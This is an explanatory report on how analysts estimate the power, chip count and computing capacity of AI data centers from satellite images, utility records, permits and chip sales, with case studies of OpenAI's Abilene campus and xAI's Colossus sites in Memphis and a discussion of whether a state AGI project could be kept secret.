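# Estimating the Scale of an AI Programme from Power Use, Construction and Chip Supply

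## What the scale of an AI programme is and what traces it leaves

Companies and governments train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers, which are buildings full of computers and the machinery that powers and cools them. The scale of an AI programme is its size in electricity, chips, computing capacity and money. Scale does not measure methods or results, so two laboratories of equal scale may build systems of very different quality. Scale still matters, because the computation that goes into the most demanding AI models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the size of AI projects from public evidence.

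Developers publish some of these numbers and keep others private. Outsiders can often estimate the missing ones, because the largest sites each cover hundreds of acres, take thousands of people to build and draw as much power as a city.

### Power, chips, computing capacity and cost

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) or Huawei's Ascend line. Engineers pack these chips close together to speed up the exchange of data between them. A single cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, and practically all of that electricity turns into heat. Blowing air through the room cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid has to carry it to large cooling units, which usually stand outdoors beside the building or on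 its roof.

Analysts state a site's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, enough for around a million American homes. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power is what the whole data center can draw, including cooling, power losses and lighting. Facility power divided by IT power gives the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the default at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Both IT power and facility power are capacities, and data centers rarely run at capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. An electricity bill shows consumption, which is usually lower than the capacity estimated from a count of cooling units.

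An analyst can estimate the other three measures from IT power. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the speed of one chip gives computing capacity in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts usually convert the result into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. One H100e is about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s at the low numerical precision common in training. Analysts can also estimate cost from power, because the price of a data center per gigawatt is fairly steady from one site to another.

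Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, in its September 2026 version, lists an estimated 237 MW of IT power, several generations of TPUs, 199,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a capital cost of $9.0 billion for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch projects that the site will reach 395 MW and 904,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2028. Power would less than double while computing capacity more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. Computing capacity has also grown faster than power at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

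Power is a loose guide to computing capacity unless the analyst also knows which chips a site uses. In late November 2026 the largest known site by IT power was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. It had 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, 1,112,000 H100e, which is almost 50 per cent more per megawatt. Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI mostly buys from Nvidia.

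Cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is being measured. Epoch's cost model now uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt. Nearly all of the gap arises because the older figure was per gigawatt of server power, while IT power includes about 14 per cent more equipment. Per gigawatt of facility power, the cost is closer to $30 billion. A headline about a "one-gigawatt data center" can refer to server, IT or facility power.

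Computing capacity is a rate. The amount of capacity a developer uses and how long they use it determine training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train one model.

### Images, utility records, permits and chip sales

The best-known traces of an AI programme are overhead images, most of them from satellites and the rest from aircraft and drones. A warehouse and a data centre can look alike from orbit, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to date when land was cleared and when a roof was added. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better, which commercial operators sell.

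Satellite images do not show the chips inside a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that imagery is of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much electricity they consume. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts this point about chips but defends images as a check on what companies announce. One of its cases is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced the project in October 2024 and promised operation by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion around August. The study notes that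 Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The April announcement also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

Utility records cover electricity and water. A power company has to plan for a customer that wants hundreds of megawatts, and it often makes the request public. The Memphis utility, for example, announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150. Records of delivered power are closer than any other trace to what a site actually uses. Water records help with sites that use evaporative cooling.

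A permit record is a public document, such as an air-quality or building permit, that a developer must file before building or running a site. Air-quality permits are especially useful because backup generators burn diesel, and the application usually lists how many there are and how large they are. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, the group of sites that Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 generators. Permits can sometimes be used to check estimates made from images. Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building at Google's Omaha site, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model calculated 210.5 MW of cooling from this. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same amount of cooling.

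Permits also have weaknesses. They describe plans, which can change. The developer of the Goodnight data center in Texas, for example, cut its project from seven buildings to as few as three or four. The largest AI sites increasingly install far less backup power than they draw at their peak, so counting generators can underestimate their power use. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, put no permits online.

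Analysts can also estimate scale from chip sales. A few companies supply nearly all AI chips, so their sales indicate how much computing capacity exists and who bought it. Epoch put the total delivered to customers by late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100e. Such totals don't show where the chips are, but they help analysts estimate how much a search for individual sites has missed. As of early December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database of data centers covered 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The remainder is not all secret, since Epoch gives priority to the biggest sites and many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant share.

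### Who reads the traces

Epoch's data are free, and anyone may copy and reuse them with credit under the terms in Epoch AI's *Overview*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also works from satellite images but sells its data center model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that has also published satellite analysis of a Chinese nuclear reactor, takes a similar approach to AI sites. The news site *Business Insider* published satellite images of the spread of American data centers in October 2025.

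Intelligence services see more than any of these, because they have their own satellites and can intercept messages and recruit people. Recruiting is easier when a site needs thousands of builders from many firms, since, as Epoch notes, it is hard to vet them all. A rival government can therefore know at least as much as open analysts find.

### State projects to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. A state AGI project is a programme to build AGI that a government runs, owns or directs, in its own buildings or those of private firms.

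Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government-led AI project to a wide audience in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would end up in charge, that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. That November, the *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its first recommendation. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and for the top priority rating in the system that ranks defence orders.

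*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, examines how a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every task, might work. After more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris expected a partnership between government and private laboratories, probably led by the Department of Energy. They also called for a new data center with security built in from the start.

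*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a US national AI project could become, without predicting that one will happen. It bases annual spending on the shares of the American economy that went to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, equivalent to $122 billion and $244 billion today. It also assumes that the government would pool private companies' chips. By the end of 2027, the project could have about 27 million H100e, draw 7.4 GW and use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train one model, about 10,000 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.

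For the 7.4 GW figure, Berg and Ho assumed 40 per cent utilisation, well below the 60 to 80 per cent that Epoch now gives as typical. At full draw the same chips would need about 18 GW, nearly as much as the 19.6 GW total facility power of all 96 sites in Epoch's database in November 2026.

### The claim and its four questions

Numbers of this size suggest that the physical footprint of a state AGI project makes its scale largely futile to hide, and so a government loses little by publishing that scale. Harris and Harris make the first of these claims. They write that such a project would use so much energy that the United States could not hide it from its rivals, and report that everyone they asked agreed, from intelligence officials to energy specialists. Epoch likewise finds the Manhattan Project a "somewhat inapt" comparison, because a buildout of this kind is much harder to keep secret.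 *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the great lengths the original project went to for secrecy, including counterintelligence networks that watched each site and its cleared workers.

This is expert opinion, though, and Harris and Harris limit it to a computing cluster in a single region. They set aside a cluster spread over several states because intelligence specialists told them that the links between campuses would be too vulnerable. That is a reason not to build one, but it isn't evidence that a rival would detect it. They also want the project far from towns, partly because municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details. So even they think that a visible project would still have details to protect. The claim also combines four questions that may have different answers.

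A gigawatt campus on open land is easy to spot, but smaller data centres may sit in existing buildings or city centres and show none of the usual signs. The Federation of American Scientists therefore limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

Whether an AI programme's scale can be measured depends on how much of the equipment stands outdoors and whether the chip type is known. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans on the outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less viable as chips run hotter.

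Open evidence is weakest on who uses a site and for what purpose. For Omaha, Epoch names the owner, the chips and the power, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the allocation, meaning the share of a site's capacity that each user or purpose receives, is often secret. A state project under the commission's plan would work through contracts with these same companies, so a rival could photograph every building and measure it well without learning which ones the government had taken over.

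The Ajman case shows that announcements can be wrong and that outsiders can sometimes catch the error. Publishing a site's power reveals little to a rival that already knows it to within a narrow margin, and the public learns only what analysts using open sources had not already worked out. Publishing how computing power is allocated would reveal something no satellite can show, and a government would have most reason to withhold that figure.

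## OpenAI's Abilene campus: estimating power and chips from satellite images

Outsiders can check nearly every step of estimating the chip count from satellite images at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, because the companies behind the site have published their own figures. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center programme that OpenAI is pursuing with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, in its version of 1 November 2026, estimates that the eight buildings have 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e of computing capacity, the second-highest capacity of any known site.

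### Finding the site and dating its construction

Epoch AI found the Abilene campus without satellite images, because the campus was already in an older database it had compiled mainly from company disclosures and press reports. Analysts usually turn to images when they know a site's county but not its address. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. An unannounced government site would therefore be harder to find than Abilene was.

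After finding the right place, analysts have to tell a data center from a warehouse, which has little around its edges except trucks and loading bays. A data center's backup generators look like thin rectangles without fans, in regular rows along the walls. A substation, which converts grid electricity to a lower voltage, is a grey slab crowded with transformers and steel frames in the United States, but in China or the United Arab Emirates it may be inside its own building.

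Cooling equipment is easier to recognise because it has fans on top. Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, have a few fans several feet across. Air-cooled chillers, which use no water, are boxes with grids of much smaller fans, which can be told apart only in the sharpest commercial images. A close-up of Abilene shows a row of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans.

Backup power would give too low an estimate of the Abilene campus's size. The *Impact Report 2024* from Crusoe, the site's developer, describes plans for a 350 MW gas-fired plant on the campus, partly to replace diesel as long-term backup. That is less than a third of the 1.2 GW that Crusoe gives for the whole campus.

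Epoch AI dated the work by comparing satellite images taken over two years. Land clearing for the two northern buildings began at the end of May 2024, which agrees with the June start Crusoe reports. By 26 September 2025, cars were parked beside building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded building 2. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase, comprising both buildings, was live. Epoch counted only building 1 as live at that point. It dated building 2 to 24 December, the completion date in a Texas regulatory filing, and an image from mid-January supports that date.

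It is harder to see whether a finished building is running. On 24 March 2026 buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked there than at the first two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, nevertheless estimated that four buildings were operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch now estimates that buildings 3 and 4 began operating on 23 May. That may still be a little early, since The Next Web reported that Oracle said in June it had delivered 42 per cent of the campus's capacity, equal to between three and three and a half buildings.

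Forecasts were even less accurate. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. That would take seven buildings at Epoch's figure of 147 MW each, but only four were running in July. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings, with a total of 618 MW.

Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings is an extrapolation. It judges that building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as building 3 had the previous September, and that building 3 was running seven months later, in April. On that schedule, building 8 would be running in October. The same page also dates building 3 to late May, which would move building 8 to late November. The latest high-resolution image is from July, so the full 824 MW depends on this comparison, while Oracle has confirmed 618 MW. All eight buildings had roofs by July, so the difference is a matter of timing.

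### From chillers to megawatts

Epoch's cooling model starts from the fact that the chillers must remove all the heat that the building produces. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit, predict how much heat a unit can remove. For an air-cooled chiller the model uses the number of fans. A separate model covers cooling towers. Two formulas then give the power of the building:

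IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The formula includes a cooling overhead because power supplies and lighting, as well as computers, heat the building. Its cooling capacity therefore has to be somewhat larger than its IT power, but it is smaller than facility power, which includes the electricity that runs the chillers. If a building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power, its chillers should be able to remove between 103 and 147 MW of heat. The estimate of IT power is proportional to the number of chillers counted, so an analyst who misses one chiller in ten will put IT power a tenth too low.

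Satellite images don't show peak PUE. Epoch's default for a company like Crusoe is 1.4, while Crusoe says it designs its data centers for an average of 1.2 to 1.3. Peak PUE is higher than the average because it has to allow for the hottest days of a Texas summer. Air cooling also needs more electricity than evaporative cooling. Epoch made a similar allowance for Stargate's next site, in neighbouring Shackelford County. The developer reported 1.4 GW of IT power there, and Epoch estimated about 2 GW for the whole facility, a ratio of 1.43.

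Epoch AI had six sources on total power at Abilene, some of them direct reports of capacity and others based on Epoch's cooling and chip models. Their estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest estimate is 29 per cent above that and the lowest is 5 per cent below.

Several estimates put each building's power near 147 MW. Crusoe's figure of 1.2 GW for eight buildings works out to 150 MW each. The campus's older 200 MW substation and newer 1 GW substation also total 1.2 GW, or 150 MW per building. Crusoe also reported 206 MW coming online in 2025, when it expected to open the first two buildings. That is 103 MW each, or 144 MW after multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4.

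The last calculation works only if the 206 MW is IT power, but Crusoe's report calls it only "data center capacity". If it were facility power, each building would have about 74 MW for its computers, which is too little for the number of chips Crusoe says it can hold. Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings also works out to 103 MW per building.

The agreement among the six sources is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the campus total, the 206 MW figure and the chip count all come from Crusoe. An error or exaggeration by Crusoe would affect all three. The chillers are separate physical evidence, but they give a much less precise estimate.

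### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides IT power by everything that one chip needs:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Abilene's first buildings use Nvidia's GB200 systems, whose chips draw 1.2 kW each. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same cabinet, and the IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Their product is 1.74 for this system, so each chip accounts for about 2.09 kW.

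For one building, 147 MW of facility power divided by 1.4 is 105 MW of IT power. At 2.09 kW per chip, that is enough for about 50,000 chips. This agrees with the figure from the developer, Crusoe, which reports that each building can operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s".

Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GB200 NVL72s per building means 50,000 single graphics chips, the only reading that fits the power supply. An NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 chips, so 50,000 cabinets would hold 3.6 million chips and need about 7.5 GW of IT power in a single building. A GB200 is a module with two chips, so 50,000 modules would hold 100,000 chips and need about 209 MW, twice what Crusoe and Oracle report per building. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single chips when they use this phrase.

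The result depends on the inputs as follows.

| Starting point for one building | IT power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the six estimates, 139 MW, peak PUE 1.4 | 99 MW | 48,000 |
| IT power from Crusoe and Oracle, 103 MW | 103 MW | 49,000 |
| Epoch's choice, 147 MW, peak PUE 1.4 | 105 MW | 50,000 |
| 147 MW, peak PUE 1.25 | 118 MW | 56,000 |
| Highest of the six estimates, 190 MW, peak PUE 1.4 | 136 MW | 65,000 |

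Epoch AI's estimate has moved between two of these rows. An earlier version of its page *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gave 421 MW for four buildings, or 105 MW each. The current version gives 412 MW, or 103 MW each, which is only about 2 per cent lower.

Crusoe's figure of 50,000 chips per building is a design maximum, so Oracle may have installed fewer. Oracle's delivery reports offer a better test. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered 131,000 graphics chips to Abilene in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Over roughly the same period, the delivered share of the campus rose from 42 to 75 per cent. If 131,000 chips are 33 per cent of the campus, the whole campus holds about 397,000, or just under 50,000 per building. This estimate is approximate because the percentages are rounded and Oracle may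 not have measured both on the last day of a quarter, but it does not depend on Crusoe's chip count or an assumed power per chip.

Epoch AI lists 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second for Abilene, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ for each of its 400,000 chips. An H100 performs just under 2 × 10¹⁵, so each Abilene chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e and one building as 127,000.

The chip type affects this figure more than any other input. Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power for each building at Google's Omaha site, but it estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, has 40,000 H100e and the third, which opened around June 2026, has 111,000. Google has not said which chips are in which building. Where the type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. An analyst who got the chips wrong by one or two generations could misjudge computing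 capacity by a factor of two or three, even with an exact power measurement.

### How accurate the cooling model has been

Epoch AI has found a site's true cooling capacity in two cases, and reports that its estimates were almost perfect in both. The Omaha check uses the industry convention that a cooling tower needs three gallons of water per minute for each "ton" of cooling, a unit equal to about 4.4 kW of heat. The flow in the permit therefore corresponds to 212 MW, compared with the model's estimate of 210.5 MW.

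This confirms the step from fans to cooling capacity but provides little evidence for the step from cooling capacity to IT power. The cooling towers of one building have a capacity of 210.5 MW, while Epoch lists 79 MW of IT power per building at the same site. The ratio is 2.7, when cooling capacity should be only slightly above IT power. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or Epoch may have given other evidence more weight. An analyst who applied only the first formula to Omaha would have put IT power at more than twice Epoch's published figure.

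In other cases Epoch AI had no true value, so it compared the model's results with a reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. Much larger errors are possible, since product specifications show that the same unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on its operating conditions. Federation of American Scientists researchers note that images don't show a fan's speed.

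Epoch expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a building at Abilene estimated at 103 MW, that means a range of about 74 to 144 MW, or 35,000 to 69,000 chips. The near-exact figure of 50,000 chips at Abilene was possible only because company statements narrowed the range.

The largest error that Epoch AI has described came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model returned an estimate of 1.5 GW. Both have fans on top, but the condensers don't evaporate water, so each fan removes far less heat. Epoch noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. It might have missed an error of a factor of two.

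The model needs visible fans, so it does not work for Amazon's standard buildings. Floor area is one alternative. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found that a data center's power capacity correlates strongly with its square footage, and used a machine learning model to fill in missing values from floor area, local climate and other features.

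Crusoe (2025) gave the area of the first two Abilene buildings as 980,000 square feet, so their 206 MW comes to about 210 watts per square foot. AI chips are packed much more densely than ordinary servers, so a model fitted to older data centers would probably underestimate an AI site's power.

### What remains of Heim and Pilz's objection

Heim and Pilz raised their doubts about estimating power, chip numbers and chip types a year before Epoch published its database. Epoch's results resolve much of the doubt about power. Counting cooling units gives IT power capacity to within a factor of about 1.4 in most cases, which is enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one. But the count does not measure consumption, since the chillers at Abilene would look the same from above if half the chips were idle.

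Thermal images might help with this, because a working data centre gives off heat through its walls, roof and chillers. Epoch already uses drones with thermal cameras at some sites to see whether they are running. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such images would probably show useful detail, but its own study used only ordinary images.

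Estimating the number of chips from images is harder. Epoch AI trusts a power estimate based on a known chip count more than one based on cooling, so images are the weaker evidence even where both exist. At Abilene the chip count agrees with the developer's figure, but Epoch used that figure, among other evidence, to choose its 147 MW, so the agreement is not an independent test of the images. Images taken before the roof goes on might help, because the foundations can show how the builders plan to lay out the rows of cabinets, and an analyst could use this to estimate how many will fit.

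Heim and Pilz were right about the type of chip. The public knows which chips are in the first buildings at Abilene because OpenAI said that Oracle had begun delivering GB200 racks in June 2025. When a company doesn't disclose its chips, Epoch relies on chip sales and a guess about timing, which works tolerably well when a few large firms buy openly from a few suppliers. If a government did not disclose its purchases, an analyst could still estimate power from the cooling equipment, but any estimate of computing capacity would be much less certain.

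Satellite images also don't show who uses a site or for what. Oracle has said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at Abilene, which could not be seen in the images. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes a neighbouring site that began as an extension of the campus for OpenAI and Oracle, reportedly drew interest from Nvidia and Meta, and finally went to Microsoft. Crews began clearing the land in November 2025, and an analyst could have dated that work to within weeks from satellite images without learning that the customer had changed.

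## xAI's Colossus sites in Memphis: utility records, permits and company statements

The first solid figures for the Memphis, Tennessee, sites came from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), whereas at Abilene outside analysts relied on figures from the companies that built the site. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI and part of his rocket company SpaceX, built two data centers in Memphis to train its Grok models. Colossus 1 opened in 2024 in a former Electrolux factory. Colossus 2 started up about a year later near the Mississippi state line and now has almost three times the power of Colossus 1. Utility statements, air permits, overhead images and company disclosures for the two sites often give different figures, usually because each covers a different part of the power supply.

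### What the utility supplied to Colossus 1

In July 2024 MLGW published a satellite image of the site marked with an existing 8 MW substation and a "future" 150 MW one. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, from the same stage of the project, describes a slightly different plan. The utility would expand the old substation to 50 MW, and xAI wanted another 100 MW, for a total of 150 MW. This needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplies the region's electricity. xAI also had to agree to cut its consumption when the grid was short of power.

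MLGW (2025) reported in its update of 5 May 2025 that the old substation still supplied 8 MW and a new one supplied 142 MW. The 150 MW total matched the plan, but the split between substations did not. xAI's request for another 150 MW would bring the total to 300 MW. MLGW expected to deliver the additional power by December if TVA approved.

Some of this information is public because local people objected to the project. Data Center Dynamics reported on a letter in which the Southern Environmental Law Center argued that ordinary customers would subsidise xAI's grid connection and that the extra load could make the supply less reliable. MLGW published its figures partly to answer such concerns.

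The utility's figures are precise, but for most of the site's life they were far below the power its computers needed. The table compares them with the IT power estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Date | Grid supply | Epoch's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 8 MW | 139 MW |
| May 2025 | 150 MW | 278 MW |
| February 2026 | 300 MW | 340 MW |

xAI closed the gap by generating its own electricity. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the company was running temporary generators while it waited for the first 150 MW. An analyst who had only the utility's records in September 2024 would have concluded that the site was a small one, when it already held about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

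In satellite imagery of the next stage of the grid connection, a Federation of American Scientists analyst saw a third substation southeast of the building, about the same size as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This agrees with MLGW's figure but was not a prediction, because the image dates from October 2025, five months after MLGW announced the second 150 MW. The inference also relied on comparison with a neighbouring substation of known capacity.

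Images were better evidence than MLGW's forecasts of when the substation started work. MLGW's update forecast autumn 2025 in one passage and December at the latest in another. Epoch saw construction still under way in the substation's yard on 19 October, and cables running from it to the building on 11 February 2026. Epoch's timeline assumes that power arrived on 7 November, but the images only show that it arrived between the October and February dates.

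### Why 300 MW was not the size of the site

The Federation also compared the utility's figure with Epoch's cooling model, which gave about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1. The Federation describes this range as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. However, 300 MW is only the power from the grid. If the cooling model estimates facility power, it should be compared with a figure that includes the on-site turbines.

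Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, counted 12 turbines of about 16.5 MW each in satellite images, which gives 198 MW, or roughly 500 MW with the grid supply. Epoch estimated 340 MW of IT power from chip numbers that Musk disclosed. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that implies about 410 to 480 MW for the whole facility. Both figures are in the upper part of the cooling range, so the published 300 MW understated the site by a quarter or more.

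The site's cooling changed during 2025, which made a count of cooling units hard to interpret. In September Epoch saw crews removing some air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers. Epoch lowered its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 MW for about seven weeks, although there was no sign that xAI had removed any chips. By February 2026 all the chillers were disconnected or gone.

Once the cooling towers were built, water records could provide another check. Evaporating a million gallons a day removes roughly 100 MW of heat, so Colossus 1 would need more than three million gallons a day at full load. MLGW's fact sheet allowed for up to one million from the city main. xAI offered to build a plant to recycle 13 million gallons of wastewater a day for itself and its neighbours. Meter readings from that plant would reflect how heavily the computers were being used.

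### The dispute over the gas turbines

MLGW has no authority over electricity that a customer generates on its own land, and it said publicly that it had no role in xAI's use of turbines. The evidence on the turbines came from the Shelby County Health Department's air-permit process and from aerial observation.

xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a flight over the site, and photographs from 31 March 2025 show 35 of them. The Federation calls this a clear violation of xAI's permit rights, and writes that the company had received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. That account is hard to square with MLGW's update, which describes the application as still pending in May 2025. If no permit was yet in force, the dispute was over whether any of the 35 turbines needed one.

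The county health department held that a temporary turbine was exempt from permitting if it stayed in one place for less than a year, and xAI said that its temporary units complied with the law. The law center replied that federal law contains no such exemption for turbines of this size.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 turbines were running and that the others were in storage. The law center then published thermal images in which 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. An ordinary aerial photograph could not have shown which turbines were running, because idle and working ones look much alike from above.

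The chip count shows that some turbines were running in May 2025, but not how many. The site then had 278 MW of IT capacity and 150 MW of grid power. At the usual 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, its computers would have drawn 167 to 222 MW before any cooling, more than the grid could supply. A foreign government or a journalist could do this check from published figures, without flying over the site.

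In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines, and the law center appealed. The Federation counted 12 on 19 October and concluded that xAI was complying with its permit. An estimate of on-site power based on the permit would have been about a quarter too high. The Decoder reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency has since found that xAI ran turbines in violation of federal law, and that SpaceX lists revoked permits among the risks to its AI business.

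The dispute shows how much these records depend on someone having a reason to collect them. The aerial photographs exist because a group of lawyers paid for a flight. A state project on military land might have no neighbours with a reason to pay for a flight, although a rival government could photograph the site without their help.

### Colossus 2 without the grid

The utility's records were an even poorer guide to the power of Colossus 2. On 22 July 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address and was not powering the supercomputer there. Three months later, the site had an estimated 239 MW of IT power. According to Cleanview, the site still had no utility power in 2026.

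The electricity comes from gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that xAI may have put them there to get faster approval. An analyst who searched only the county's air-permit files in Memphis would have missed them. Images show the turbines and cables, as well as large batteries beside the data center.

MLGW's records were more useful as evidence of xAI's plans, since a request for power can show what a company hopes to build even if the utility never supplies any. The May 2025 update mentions an initial request for 260 MW at the new site and discussions of 260 MW to 1.1 GW. The update came five months before the first computers started, and it correctly suggested that Colossus 2 would be much bigger than Colossus 1.

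SpaceX reported the chip numbers in its S-1, the registration document it had to file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Companies are legally liable for false statements in such filings. SpaceX reported a first cluster of about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips with about 210 MW of "compute power", and a second of 110,000 newer GB300 chips with 220 MW. A further expansion would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW.

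These figures add up to 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Epoch takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers and adds its usual 14 per cent, which gives 946 MW of IT power.

The filing can also be used to check the method Epoch used at Abilene, where it assumed about 2.09 kW of IT power per GB200 chip. SpaceX's numbers for its first cluster work out to 2.18 kW per chip if "compute power" means server power and 1.91 kW if it means IT power. Both figures are within 10 per cent of Epoch's assumption, so using either would change the chip count at Abilene little.

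The filing lists the last 220,000 chips as a planned expansion, so images are still needed to check whether it was built. Epoch concluded from images that the expansion was complete by mid-June 2026. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both slightly below the 946 MW that the filing implies. In September 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers at the site and estimated that they could support 200 MW. SemiAnalysis gave the same figure at about the same time, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Both estimates were close to the 210 MW that SpaceX later disclosed.

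Analysts were less accurate about timing. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, but it seems to have done so between April and June. Chip counts also vary, with Cleanview's figure of roughly 550,000 a quarter higher than the filing's total.

SpaceX chose much of what to disclose, even in a legal filing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes an earlier draft in which the company put the cost of its first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The figure probably excludes the chips, since Epoch's cost model allows $12 million per megawatt for land, buildings and utility works alone. SpaceX removed it from the public version, and satellite images could not have supplied it because they don't show what a company paid.

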